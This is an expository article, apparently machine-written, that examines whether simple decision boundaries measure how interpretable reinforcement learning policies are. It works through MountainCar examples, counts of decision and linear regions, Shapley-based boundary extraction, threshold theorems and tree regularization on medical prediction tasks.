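# Decision-boundary simplicity as a measure of how interpretable a learned policy is

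## Learned policies, decision boundaries and the case for simplicity

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state of a task. It divides the possible states into regions that each have one action, and its decision boundaries are the borders where the action changes. Researchers often take simple boundaries as a sign that a policy is interpretable. They tend to conclude that a person can understand the policy when the boundaries are few and plain, or when a small decision tree reproduces them. The policies here come from reinforcement learning, in which a program finds a rule by trial and error and usually stores it in a neural network, as thousands or millions of numbers that nobody can read directly.

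### A policy as a map

A standard exercise contains all the parts. In MountainCar, which goes back to Andrew Moore's 1990 doctoral thesis, an underpowered car sits in a valley and has to reach a flag on the hill to its right. Gymnasium's *Mountain Car* page, in the documentation of a common library of such tasks, gives the full rules. The state consists of two state variables, the position $x$ (from −1.2 to 0.6) and the velocity $v$ (from −0.07 to 0.07, positive to the right). There are three actions: push left ($a=0$), do nothing ($a=1$) and push right ($a=2$). At each time step the car moves according to

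$$v_{t+1} = v_t + 0.001\,(a_t - 1) - 0.0025\cos(3x_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + v_{t+1}.$$

The cosine term represents gravity. At $x=0$, partway up the right-hand slope, gravity reduces the velocity by 0.0025 per step and the engine can add only 0.001, so a car that stops there rolls back whatever the action. The car has to drive up the left slope first and use the speed it gains on the way down.

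The reward is a number that the program receives after each step. In MountainCar it is −1 per step, and an episode ends when the car reaches position 0.5 or after 200 steps. The return is the total reward over an episode, so it is −120 if the car arrives in 120 steps and −200 if it never arrives. A reinforcement learning program runs many episodes and shifts its policy towards actions that led to a higher return.

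People can also write a policy for this task by hand. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the rule that the car should accelerate right if its velocity is greater than zero. If we add that the car should otherwise accelerate left, the engine always pushes in the direction the car is already moving, which makes each swing larger. A decision region is a connected set of states in which the policy chooses the same action. Plotted with position on the horizontal axis and velocity on the vertical axis, this policy has two decision regions separated by one boundary, the horizontal line $v=0$.

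A slightly richer map comes from a linear policy that Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print in full. It computes one score per action and takes the action with the highest score:

$$\begin{aligned} y_0 &= 0.969x - 30.830v + 0.575 &&\text{(left)}\\ y_1 &= -0.205x + 22.592v - 0.630 &&\text{(nothing)}\\ y_2 &= -0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054 &&\text{(right)} \end{aligned}$$

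For a car at rest at $x=-0.5$, the scores are about 0.09, −0.53 and 0.44, so the policy pushes right. The boundaries lie where the two best scores are equal. Setting $y_0=y_2$ gives the slanted line $v = 0.044x + 0.013$, with "left" below it and "right" above. Setting $y_1=y_2$ gives $v = -0.039x + 0.048$. Above this line, the car is so fast, or so far to the right, that the policy leaves the engine off. These two lines form all of the boundaries except a short stretch near the flag where "left" meets "nothing".

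Trained networks can produce much messier decision boundaries. Dhebar, Deb and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees*, plotted 10,000 states from 92 successful MountainCar runs of a trained policy, coloured by action. The three colours were mixed together in the lower part of the plot, so any rule that separated them exactly would have been complicated. The researchers then searched for a simpler policy and found one with two curved boundaries, one of which is $|1.39 - 0.28\hat{x}^2 - 0.30\hat{v}^2| = 0.53$, where the hats mark rescaled variables. This formula is easy to read, but most people would find it hard to evaluate in their heads.

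Such maps need a discrete set of actions. In one version of MountainCar, the action is any force between −1 and 1. *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (2025) draws policies for this version as heat maps, where the only natural border is between negative and positive force. The maps also need a small number of state variables. CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, has four, while the version of the Atari game Seaquest that Kohler and colleagues use has 180. Boundaries still exist in a space of 180 dimensions, but nobody can see them, so a claim that they are simple has to be based on a numerical measure.

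### Networks, trees and distillation

The usual network in this literature is a multilayer perceptron with ReLU units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive, and zero otherwise. The units are arranged in layers, each feeding the next, and the last layer gives one score per action. A MountainCar network with two hidden layers of 64 units has 4,547 adjustable parameters.

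A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to single state variables, such as "is the velocity above zero?", until it reaches a leaf that names an action. In *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021) describe these tests as dividing the state space into axis-parallel partitions, which are rectangles on the MountainCar plane. The hand-written velocity rule is a tree with one test and two leaves. Such trees can only approximate the linear policy's slanted line with a staircase, and a closer fit takes more steps. An oblique tree compares a weighted sum of state variables with a threshold, so it can represent the slanted line with a single test. But people find oblique cuts harder to read than plain comparisons, as Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026) note in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*.

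Distillation trains a simpler model, the student, to imitate a trained policy, the teacher. A standard algorithm fits the student to examples of states paired with the actions the teacher takes there. In behaviour cloning, the simplest form, all the examples come from the teacher's own episodes. The student's small mistakes then carry it into states the teacher never visited, where it has no examples. DAgger fixes this by running the student, labelling the states it reaches with the teacher's actions, adding them to the examples and fitting again. Kohler and colleagues got better students from DAgger than from behaviour cloning, both on classic control tasks and on simulated robots.

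Fidelity is the share of states in which student and teacher choose the same action. The simple policy that Dhebar and colleagues found chose a different action from its teacher in about 8.1% of states, a fidelity of roughly 92%. Fidelity depends on which states one counts.

A distilled tree can be large. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, distilled a MountainCar network into trees with a limit of up to 2,048 leaves, and the trees stopped growing at 340. These trees divide a two-dimensional state space into 340 rectangles to choose among only three actions. Some splits in distilled trees are redundant because both of their leaves give the same action, and Ringer and Tokic merge such pairs without changing the policy. Topin and colleagues attribute part of the size of distilled trees to needless intricacies in the teacher network.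 Their method avoids distillation by training a network under constraints that keep its behaviour exactly equivalent to a tree's throughout.

### What "transparent" can mean

Most of the vocabulary for judging these models comes from Lipton (2016), who complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that papers called their models interpretable without defining the word. Lipton divides transparency into simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency. Lipton wrote mainly about models that learn from labelled examples, but Topin and colleagues and Kohler and colleagues have since applied these distinctions to policies.

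Simulatability is transparency of the model as a whole. In the strict sense, a model is simulatable if a person can hold all of it in mind at once. In a more practical sense, it is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. Lipton distinguished the size of a model from the computation needed for one decision, because reading the whole model and tracing a single decision take different amounts of work. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves contains 1,023 tests, but each decision uses only ten of them. Networks have no comparable shortcut, since nearly every weight can affect every action. A large tree may therefore suit someone who wants to check one action, while a compact network may suit someone who wants to know the whole policy. Lipton concluded that no class of model, including decision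 trees, is interpretable in itself.

A model is decomposable if each of its parts has an intuitive explanation of its own. A test on velocity meets this standard, but even a small tree fails it if it tests an anonymous or heavily engineered input. Lipton also warned that parts can look more intuitive than they are. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has age as an input.

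Lipton uses "algorithmic transparency" to describe a property of the learning procedure. One can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution, but one generally can't prove this for deep networks. Later work uses the term more broadly. Topin and colleagues include a computer's ability to verify properties of a finished tree, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies the term to models whose path from input to output can be examined.

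Boundary simplicity is relevant to a policy's simulatability but barely relevant to its decomposability or algorithmic transparency. Decomposability concerns the parts of the tree or network that computes the policy, and algorithmic transparency concerns the training that produced it, so two policies with identical boundaries can differ in both.

### Why researchers want a number

The obvious way to test whether people understand a policy is to ask them to use it. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, rank experiments with real users on real tasks highest in their scheme for evaluation, with simplified tasks for lay people as a cheaper substitute. Both take time and money, and often need the approval of an ethics board. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) reports that researchers often regard user studies as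 the gold standard, but that the studies are expensive, prone to bias and hard to scale. Scale is a serious obstacle in reinforcement learning. Kohler and colleagues produced roughly 40,000 distilled policies for a single paper, which is too many to test with volunteers.

A proxy measure, a number computed in place of a test with people, removes that obstacle and gives a training algorithm something to optimise. Doshi-Velez and Kim accepted proxies only for a class of models that someone has already validated with people, or for a method too immature to justify the expense of such a test. Ringer and Tokic, who score their trees by the number of leaves, concede that the link to human understanding still needs to be tested in controlled user studies.

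Even with unlimited volunteers, researchers would still have to decide what to test them on. Lipton wrote in 2016 that interpretability had "no formal technical meaning". Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, still call the formal conditions for an interpretable model an open question, and answer it only relative to a chosen kind of user. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, doubt that a single best definition exists, and treat interpretability as a set of constraints that changes with the domain. Sparsity, meaning few variables and few rules, is usually one of those constraints when the data are a table of meaningful quantities. It makes little sense for photographs, because using only a handful of pixels would not make a classifier easier to understand. Control tasks such as MountainCar have a few named physical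 variables, so they are much more like tables than photographs, which helps explain why simplicity has seemed a natural measure of interpretability for them.

### The argument in four premises

Papers seldom spell out the step from simple boundaries to an interpretable policy. Written out, it needs four premises:

1. The decision boundaries fix what a policy with discrete actions does.
2. The complexity of the boundaries has a numerical measure that does not depend on arbitrary choices.
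3. The lower the number, the more easily a person works out which action the policy takes.
4. A person who can work out the action understands the policy.

Premises 1 and 2 are about mathematics, and premises 3 and 4 are about people. The conclusion that policies with simpler boundaries are more interpretable depends on all four being true.

Premise 1 is close to true by definition. If a policy always takes the same action in the same state, then a map with one action written in each region specifies the policy completely. Whether a network, a tree or three lines of arithmetic produced the map, the car makes the same journey from the same start and earns the same return. Pokou (2026) builds a theory on this observation in *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes*. Pokou argues that once the policy is fixed, only the places where the decision changes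 determine the partition of the state space, and a full table of state values holds more information than is needed to reconstruct the policy. Pokou's theorems cover problems in which the best action changes in an orderly way, for instance at a threshold, but the basic point holds without that restriction.

The best case for premise 2 is that the alternative, measuring the program that computes the policy, can give results that depend on how the program is written. When Kohler and colleagues timed policies in their original software form, they got almost the same result for models of one class with very different numbers of parameters. The timings became informative only after they rewrote every policy as plain step-by-step Python. A property of the map does not depend on programming style. Pokou lists several candidate measures, including the number of connected regions and which regions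 touch, all of which stay the same however the policy is represented. Ringer and Tokic similarly call their leaf count "invariant to syntactic variations".

Boundary complexity has been measured in some classifiers, which assign labels to inputs as a discrete policy assigns actions to states. Ramamurthy (2018), in *Topological Data Analysis of Decision Boundaries with Application to Model Selection*, measured the topology of network boundaries, roughly their separate pieces and holes. *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers* (2023) uses the fact that a ReLU network's boundary consists of flat pieces to count them, and compares a boundary with 491 pieces to one with 254. The same paper describes measuring boundary complexity for classifiers in general as an open problem.

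Premise 3 rests on the limits of human attention. Barbiero and colleagues give the example of a rule with a thousand conditions, which is well defined but useless to a human reader. In *Beyond Sparsity*, Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) trained networks to have boundaries that a small decision tree can approximate. They argued that people can step through a tree with a few nodes, while even a network of a few dozen units has too many connections to follow. They therefore scored each network by the average path length of its tree, meaning the mean number of tests before a leaf. In MountainCar, the velocity rule takes one comparison, the linear policy takes six multiplications, and the network with two layers of 64 units takes more than 4,000.

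As for premise 4, a feeling of understanding is easy to have and hard to check, whereas a prediction is right or wrong. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore propose forward simulation as a test, in which a person is given an explanation and an input and tries to predict the model's output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses this idea to score explanations. The score is how often people correctly predict the model's behaviour with the explanation, minus how often they do so without it, on cases they have not seen before.

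The ability is also useful in practice. Wu and colleagues had doctors in mind, who could change a patient's values slightly to see how the output changes, or check the intermediate steps against their medical knowledge. In a small example from control, Rudin and colleagues drew a decision-tree policy for CartPole as a map of the pole's angle against the speed of its tip. The map makes it easy to see that the policy isn't left-right symmetric, even though the task is.

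## Counting decision regions and linear pieces

Judging a policy's interpretability by the simplicity of its decision boundaries requires a measure of complexity that does not depend on arbitrary choices. The most direct candidates are the number of decision regions, the length of the boundaries and how much they bend. Researchers also count linear regions, the sets of inputs on which a ReLU network computes a single linear function. That count describes the network more than the policy, and it can be large even when the policy has one straight boundary.

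### Regions, length and curvature

Pokou defines several of these measures for policies that choose among finitely many actions without randomness. Region complexity $C_R$ is the total number of decision regions. Dividing it by the number of actions gives the fragmentation index $F$, the average number of separate regions per action. Boundary complexity $C_B$ is the number of pairs of actions whose regions touch. Decision complexity is a weighted sum of the three:

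$$C_D = w_B C_B + w_R C_R + w_F F.$$

The MountainCar rule "push the way the car is moving" has $C_R=2$, $F=1$ and $C_B=1$. A policy that cuts the plane into ten horizontal stripes, alternating between left and right, has $C_R=10$ and $F=5$, but its $C_B$ is also 1 because two actions can form only one pair. With two actions, "boundary complexity" is therefore the same for one boundary line as for nine. Pokou also doesn't specify the weights, and with three or more actions, changing them can reverse the ranking of two policies.

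The length of a decision boundary depends on the units of the state variables. Pokou's $L$ is the total length of the boundaries in two dimensions, their area in three, and so on. In MountainCar the position spans 1.8 units and the velocity 0.14, so the horizontal boundary $v=0$ is 1.8 long, while a vertical boundary at $x=-0.5$ is 0.14 long, about thirteen times shorter. If we rescale both variables to run from 0 to 1, both boundaries have length 1, although neither policy has changed. Pokou's index of irregularity divides $L$ by the square root of the total area of the regions. That total is the area of the state space, so within one task the index ranks policies exactly as $L$ does.

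Measuring boundary length also penalizes decision trees. Suppose a policy's boundary is the diagonal of a unit square, which has length $\sqrt{2}\approx1.41$. A tree can follow the diagonal only with a staircase, which has length 2 from corner to corner however small its steps are. As the steps shrink, the tree agrees with the policy in almost every state, but its boundary stays 41% longer.

Curvature is the rate at which a boundary changes direction. A ReLU network's boundary consists of flat pieces and bends only where they meet, so we have to count the pieces or add up the angles between them instead of measuring curvature. Bending also depends on the choice of variables. The curved MountainCar boundary that Dhebar and colleagues found becomes a pair of straight lines if we plot it against the squares of the rescaled position and velocity.

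The number of decision regions does not change under any continuous and reversible change of variables, which makes it the best of these candidates for premise 2. But it ignores shape, so a region with a smooth edge and a region with a hundred notches both count as one.

### Linear regions

The velocity rule needs no network, but a network can compute it. Take

$$f(v) = \mathrm{ReLU}(v) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-v) + 0.1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v-0.02) + 0.1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v-0.04),$$

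and let the car push right when $f(v)$ is positive and left when it is negative. The four units switch on and off at three velocities:

| Velocity | Units that are on | $f(v)$ | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0 | second | $v$ | left |
| 0 to 0.02 | first | $v$ | right |
| 0.02 to 0.04 | first, third | $1.1v - 0.002$ | right |
| above 0.04 | first, third, fourth | $1.2v - 0.006$ | right |

The policy has two decision regions and one boundary, $v=0$. The number of linear regions depends on the definition. The network has four if a region is a band of states with the same units switched on, but three if a region is a stretch on which the output follows one formula, because $f(v)=v$ on both sides of zero. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six conflicting definitions in use and traced small errors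 in earlier papers to the confusion. Under the most inclusive definition, the line $v=0$, where all four units are off, is a fifth region.

Under all six definitions, the number of linear regions can grow while the policy stays the same. We could add a hundred more units of the form $0.1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v-c)$, each with a different positive $c$, and each would add a linear region without moving the boundary. The formula $f(v)=v$ gives the same policy with one linear region. A function can also have more decision regions than linear pieces. For example, a W-shaped function with four linear pieces can cross zero four times, which gives five decision regions.

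The number of linear pieces puts an upper bound on the number of decision regions. Suppose we divide the state space into $R$ convex pieces on which the network is linear. Within one piece, every action's score is a linear function of the state, so the states where a given action scores highest form a single convex patch. A policy with $k$ actions therefore has at most $kR$ decision regions. This is only an upper bound, so a network with many linear pieces can still have few decision regions.

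Exact counts are also hard to get. Stargalla and colleagues proved that counting linear regions is #P-hard even for networks with one hidden layer, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it unless a widely held conjecture is false. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether a network has more than one linear region is NP-hard, under definitions based only on the function the network computes. These are worst-case results, and several algorithms can list the regions of particular networks.

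### Linear regions along a trajectory

Regions are much easier to count along a line. *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues, 2022) uses this approach to study how policies change during training. The researchers described each state by its activation pattern, a string with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. They joined the successive states of an episode with straight segments and counted how often the pattern changed along these segments.

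The count is exact. Along a segment, the input to each first-layer unit changes linearly, so it passes through zero at most once, and one can solve for the point where it does. These points cut the segment into intervals. Within an interval the first layer's output is linear, so the same calculation works for the second layer, and so on to the last. If $R_T$ is the number of region crossings, $N$ the number of units and $L$ the length of the trajectory in state space, the density of regions is

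$$\rho = \frac{R_T}{N L}.$$

For the four-unit network above, a segment from $v=-0.05$ to $v=0.05$ at a fixed position has three crossings and length 0.1, so $\rho = 3/(4\times0.1) = 7.5$. The action changes once along this segment.

Cohan and colleagues trained policies on four tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo (HalfCheetah, Walker, Ant and Swimmer), in which a simulated body learns to move. They used 18 network shapes, with 32 to 192 units in one to four hidden layers, and trained each from five random seeds with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They hypothesized that training would create more linear regions in the parts of the state space that the policy visits often, where finer control would help. To test this, they recorded a trajectory of the finished policy and counted how many region boundaries that same trajectory crossed in earlier versions of the policy.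 In HalfCheetah, the number of crossings rose gradually by about 50% over training. They called this increase moderate and concluded that the final policy's complexity does not come mainly from an increase in the number of regions along its path.

This finding concerns expressivity, the range of functions a network can represent. The number of crossings was roughly proportional to the number of units, with a small extra increase for deeper networks, which agrees with earlier results on image classifiers. We can learn little about readability from it, because the four tasks have continuous actions, and so no decision boundaries to compare with the linear regions, and because nobody tried to read the policies.

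A side experiment by Cohan and colleagues gives a further reason for doubt. They trained networks by behaviour cloning on data from finished HalfCheetah policies. These networks had significantly fewer crossings, and the density of crossings showed no general rise during training. Their trajectories were also shorter, so they did not behave exactly like the original policies. But the two explanations the researchers proposed were the order of the training data and the initial weights, neither of which would matter to someone reading the finished policy.

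Later work focuses more on the network itself. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) defines a local measure of the density of linear regions and relates it to the network's total variation, meaning how much the output changes over the input space. The purpose is to connect linear regions with robustness, and the paper does not address readability.

### Extracting a boundary equation

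A researcher who wants a readable boundary can also skip the counting and try to write the boundary down. Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, do this with a method called SILVER, which uses Shapley values. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its players. Here the players are the state variables and the earnings are the policy's output. Let $g(C)$ be the average action when we know only the variables in the set $C$. With two variables, the share of the velocity is

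$$\phi_v = \tfrac12\,[\,g(\{v\}) - g(\varnothing)\,] + \tfrac12\,[\,g(\{x,v\}) - g(\{x\})\,],$$

which is the average difference that learning the velocity makes, over both orders in which we could learn the two variables.

If the velocity rule outputs −1 for left and +1 for right, and the car is equally likely to be moving either way at every position, then $g(\varnothing)$ and $g(\{x\})$ are both 0. When the car is moving right, $g(\{v\})$ and $g(\{x,v\})$ are both 1, so $\phi_v=1$ and $\phi_x=0$. The Shapley vector $(\phi_x,\phi_v)$ is therefore $(0,1)$ in every state where the car moves right and $(0,-1)$ in every state where it moves left.

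SILVER computes such vectors for states from 100 episodes of a trained network and groups them into as many clusters as there are actions. It finds points equally far from two cluster centres, retrieves the corresponding stored states, and fits a line to those states by linear regression. The line becomes the boundary of a new policy.

The middle of this procedure is weak because distance between Shapley vectors does not show which states are close to the boundary on the MountainCar plane. Li and colleagues prove that, for a deterministic policy, all Shapley vectors are equally far from the surface that separates the actions. In the example, cars moving right at 0.001 and 0.07 have the same vector. The fitted line therefore depends on which states the look-up happens to return, so the safest check is to run the new policy.

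Li and colleagues did this for networks trained with three standard algorithms, DQN, PPO and A2C. In CartPole, all the extracted policies reached the maximum return of 500. In MountainCar, where they allowed only left and right, the rule extracted from the DQN network is to push left if

$$0.013x - v + 0.0033 > 0,$$

and right otherwise. Its boundary stays within about 0.013 of $v=0$ over the whole range of positions, so it is almost the hand-written rule. The line for PPO is $v = 0.35x - 0.3$. This lies between −0.72 and −0.09, but the car's velocity never falls below −0.07. Read literally, the policy always pushes right and the car never leaves the valley. The A2C line, near $v=-0.12$, has the same defect. Yet Li and colleagues report that both of these policies did better than the networks they came from over ten episodes. The coefficients presumably apply to rescaled variables. An equation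 with three numbers is useless to a reader who does not know the scale.

The straightness of these boundaries is also not evidence about the networks, because linear regression produces a flat boundary whatever the original looks like. Only the return and the fidelity can show whether a flat boundary was good enough. Qian and Zhao (2026) add in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* that the method's boundary points become ambiguous when there are more than two actions.

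### When simple boundaries are guaranteed

For some tasks, one can prove without training anything that the optimal policy has simple boundaries. The typical case is a threshold policy, such as replacing a machine part once its wear passes a certain level, which may depend on other variables such as the part's price. Pokou writes the state as $(x,z)$, where $x$ is the ordered variable and $z$ is everything else. For two neighbouring actions, the policy chooses the lower one when $x < b(z)$ and the higher one when $x \ge b(z)$, so the boundary is the graph of $b$.

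Pokou's theorems require the states and actions to be ordered. A higher state must bring at least as much immediate reward and must make higher states more likely at the next step. The advantage of a higher action over a lower one must also not shrink as the state rises. This last condition, known as increasing differences, makes the best action rise with the state. A further condition makes the decision regions convex. Under all these conditions, every action has exactly one region, so $C_R$ equals the number of actions $|\mathcal{A}|$, $F=1$, and at most $|\mathcal{A}|-1$ pairs of actions have regions that touch. None of these numbers depends on the number of state variables.

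The threshold theorem as printed makes two assumptions that together rule out a threshold. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the long-run value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $D(s)=Q(s,a_2)-Q(s,a_1)$ be the advantage of a higher action $a_2$ over a lower one $a_1$. The theorem assumes increasing differences, which require $D(s_2)\ge D(s_1)$ whenever $s_2$ is above $s_1$. It also assumes submodularity, which amounts to the opposite inequality, $D(s_2)\le D(s_1)$. Both can hold only if the two sides are equal, which means the advantage of one action over another never changes as the state rises. There is then no reason to switch actions, and so no threshold. Dropping submodularity fixes the theorem, since increasing differences already give the classical result that the best action rises with the state.

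MountainCar does not meet the theory's conditions. If higher means further right and faster, a higher state should lead to a higher next state. But a car at $x=0$ loses 0.0025 of velocity to gravity in one step, while a car at $x=-0.5$ loses only about 0.0002, so the car that started further right ends up slower. The velocity rule is still a working threshold policy, with the threshold at zero. Pokou's conditions are sufficient for a simple boundary, but a task can have a good policy with a simple boundary without meeting them.

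Pokou claims that simple boundaries make a policy easier to reconstruct from queries. The learner in the experiments is a program that submits a state and receives the policy's action. When two states get different actions, it queries a state between them and keeps halving the gap until it has located the boundary. On artificial policies with two state variables and smooth, ordered boundaries, the program's reconstruction after 1,000 queries disagreed with the original in 0.5% of states, compared with 11.9% when it queried states at random. With about 22,000 queries, the disagreement fell to 0.004%. On policies without regular boundaries, the disagreement was still 18.6% after a similar number of queries.

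This is good evidence that boundary geometry affects how much data a program needs, but not that people understand such policies, and Pokou does not claim otherwise. A person might also find a boundary by trying out cases, but would not halve an interval twenty times in their head.

Another of Pokou's results bears on why trained networks have messy boundaries. If a learner's estimates of $Q$ are wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, its policy can differ from the optimal one only in states where the values of the best and second-best actions differ by at most $2\varepsilon$. In those states the errors determine which action the policy chooses, and the choices can form any pattern. An intricate boundary may therefore be noise in states where the choice of action hardly matters.

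### States that the policy never visits

All of these measures depend on which states are included. A car near the flag cannot be moving left at full speed, because it would have had to come from beyond the flag, where the episode would already have ended. If a network chooses an odd action in a small, isolated region of such unreachable states, that region adds one to the number of decision regions and lengthens the boundary, but it never affects how the policy behaves.

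Counting every state equally penalises a policy for choices it never has to make. *STACHE* (2025), which explains single decisions, maps the connected set of states around a given state in which the action stays the same, and deliberately includes states unreachable from there. This suits someone asking how far conditions could change before the decision changed. For predicting ordinary episodes, states should count in proportion to how often they occur.

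The choice of trajectory can reverse the trend in region density. Cohan and colleagues found that density rose during training when measured along a fixed trajectory from the finished policy. It fell when measured along trajectories from the current policy, because those trajectories grew longer as the policy improved. Along trajectories of random actions, it declined very slightly. All three densities were in the same range by the end of training.

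Weighting by visits makes policies harder to compare, because two policies visit different states. A policy that stays in one corner of the state space may look simple only because it never leaves. A fair comparison needs a common set of states, which someone has to choose. Premise 2 therefore holds only in a weaker form. The number of decision regions does not depend on units or programming style, but it does depend on which states one counts.

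### Continuous and random actions

Boundaries determine what a policy does only together with the action in each region, so Premise 1 is not strictly correct. A policy that always pushes against the car's motion has the same boundary as the velocity rule, $v=0$, and the same value on every geometric measure, but it brakes the car, which stays in the valley. Both policies are equally easy to read, so this weakens the argument only a little.

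Continuous actions are a more serious problem. A deterministic policy then maps each state to a single continuous action (*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, 2026). For example, in the version of MountainCar where the action is a force between −1 and 1, a policy could set the force to $v/0.07$, where $v$ is the car's velocity. This is about as simple as a policy can be, but the force changes with any change in velocity. Pokou defines the boundary as the set of states around which the action is not constant, so this policy's boundary is the entire state space.

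One could divide the forces into intervals and treat each as an action, which is how Li and colleagues plan to extend SILVER. The policy $v/0.07$ then has ten decision regions with ten intervals and a hundred with a hundred, so the count mostly reflects the width of the intervals. Counting linear regions fails for discrete actions, but it is more sensible for continuous actions because the network's output is the action itself. The count then describes the policy, provided that one counts the formulas the network computes and not its patterns of active units. Counted this way, $v/0.07$ has one linear region.

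Random policies break premise 1 in another way. Suppose that a policy pushes right with probability

$$p(v) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-v/T}},$$

where $T$ controls how random it is. The more likely action changes at $v=0$ for every value of $T$. At a velocity of 0.02, the car pushes right 98% of the time if $T=0.005$, but only 60% of the time if $T=0.05$. The two policies have the same boundary and behave quite differently. To describe them one would need several contour lines, for example where the probability of pushing right is 10%, 50% and 90%. These lines lie close together for the first policy and far apart for the second. One can also remove the randomness by always taking the more likely action, but the result is a different policy, and its return has to be measured again.

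## Scoring a network by the decision tree that imitates it

Counting a network's decision regions exactly is seldom practical, so many researchers instead fit a decision tree to the network's outputs and report the tree's number of leaves, its depth (the most tests on any path) or its average path length. These measures are closer to premise 3 than a count of regions is, because they count steps that a person would carry out. But they describe the tree, and the same policy can have a tree with two leaves or hundreds, depending on which variables describe the state.

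### The path-length algorithm

The networks that Wu and colleagues scored by average path length in 2017 answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient will need a ventilator. The algorithm takes a network with weights $W$ and a fixed set of example inputs $x_1,\dots,x_N$, and has four steps:

1. Run the network on every example and record its answers. The correct answers play no part.
2. Fit a decision tree $T_W$ that predicts the recorded answers from the inputs.
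3. Prune the tree by trying to remove each leaf in turn, and keep the change if it lowers the tree's error on a separate set of examples.
4. Send every example down the tree, count the tests it meets, and take the average:

$$\Omega(W) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathrm{length}(T_W, x_n).$$

A network that computes the MountainCar velocity rule has $\Omega=1$. A network that gives the same answer everywhere has $\Omega=0$.

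Wu and colleagues preferred path length to the number of nodes because a node count can penalise an accurate tree that settles most cases quickly and needs many tests only for a few outliers. Suppose the first test of tree A settles 95% of the examples, and the other 5% go on to a subtree with five levels and 32 leaves. Tree A has 33 leaves, but its average path length is only $0.95\times1+0.05\times6=1.25$. Tree B has only four leaves, but each is two tests deep, so its average path length is 2 and it scores as less simple than A. But for someone who has to approve the whole policy, A's 32 rarely used leaves may matter most, because the rare cases they handle can include emergencies.

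### Training a network to have a small tree

Wu and colleagues also used the score to change the network. They added it to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\min_W \; \sum_n \mathrm{loss}\big(y_n, \hat{y}_n(x_n,W)\big) + \lambda\,\Omega(W).$$

The loss measures how far the network's prediction $\hat{y}_n$ is from the correct answer $y_n$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly complexity is penalized. This approach is called tree regularization. The usual regularizers, L1 and L2, instead penalize the absolute or squared size of the weights.

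Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the total. $\Omega$ gives no such direction. A tiny change in one weight usually leaves the tree exactly as it was, and occasionally makes it jump to a different shape. The researchers therefore trained a second, much smaller network $\hat\Omega$, with 25 hidden units, to estimate the path length from the weights of the first:

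$$\min_\xi \; \sum_{j}\big(\Omega(W_j) - \hat\Omega(W_j,\xi)\big)^2 + \epsilon\lVert\xi\rVert^2.$$

Here $\xi$ stands for the small network's weights, and each $W_j$ is a setting of the main network's weights for which a tree had been fitted and its true path length computed. The estimate changes smoothly with $W$, so gradient descent can optimize it.

Each training step supplies only one new weight setting $W_j$, and old settings become irrelevant as the weights drift. Wu and colleagues therefore kept only recent settings and added random ones and some from separate runs without a penalty. With these, the estimate tracked the true path length well. A larger estimator with 100 hidden units overfitted, and its estimates soon stopped following the true path length. Training took less than twice as long as with an L2 penalty.

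The method's first test was a toy problem of classifying 500 points in a unit square by whether they lay above the parabola $y=5(x-0.5)^2+0.4$, with 10% of the labels near the curve flipped. The network had layers of 100, 100 and 10 units, far more than the task needs, so that it could bend its boundary around the wrong labels. Strong L1 and L2 penalties straightened the boundary into a line that separated the classes badly. Strong tree regularization produced a boundary of horizontal and vertical pieces that still separated them well. Among networks with path lengths below five, the tree-regularized ones predicted best.

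This comparison favours tree regularization, because it was the only method that penalized path length. The L1 and L2 penalties produced straight lines, which were also simple by any of the geometric measures, but a decision tree must be large to approximate a slanted line.

### Sepsis and HIV

The main experiments used medical records. The sepsis data covered 11,786 intensive-care patients, with 35 hourly vital signs and laboratory results and five outcomes to predict, including death in hospital and ventilator use. The HIV data covered 53,236 patients, with 40 measurements per visit and 15 outcomes. Wu and colleagues used recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one time step to the next. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

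Tree regularization gave the best predictions among models with small trees. On the sepsis task, the gain in AUC was 0.05 to 0.1 at path lengths of 2 to 10. The gain was 0.03 to 0.15 at path lengths of 10 to 15 for predicting a dangerously low count of CD4 immune cells in HIV patients. Decision trees trained directly on the data did not reach the same combination of accuracy and size.

These are prediction tasks, so a wrong prediction about a patient does not change the next measurement in the record, whereas a policy's action in a control task changes the next state. The results show that one can train a network so that a small tree imitates it, without the network losing much accuracy, but they do not show that the same holds for a policy.

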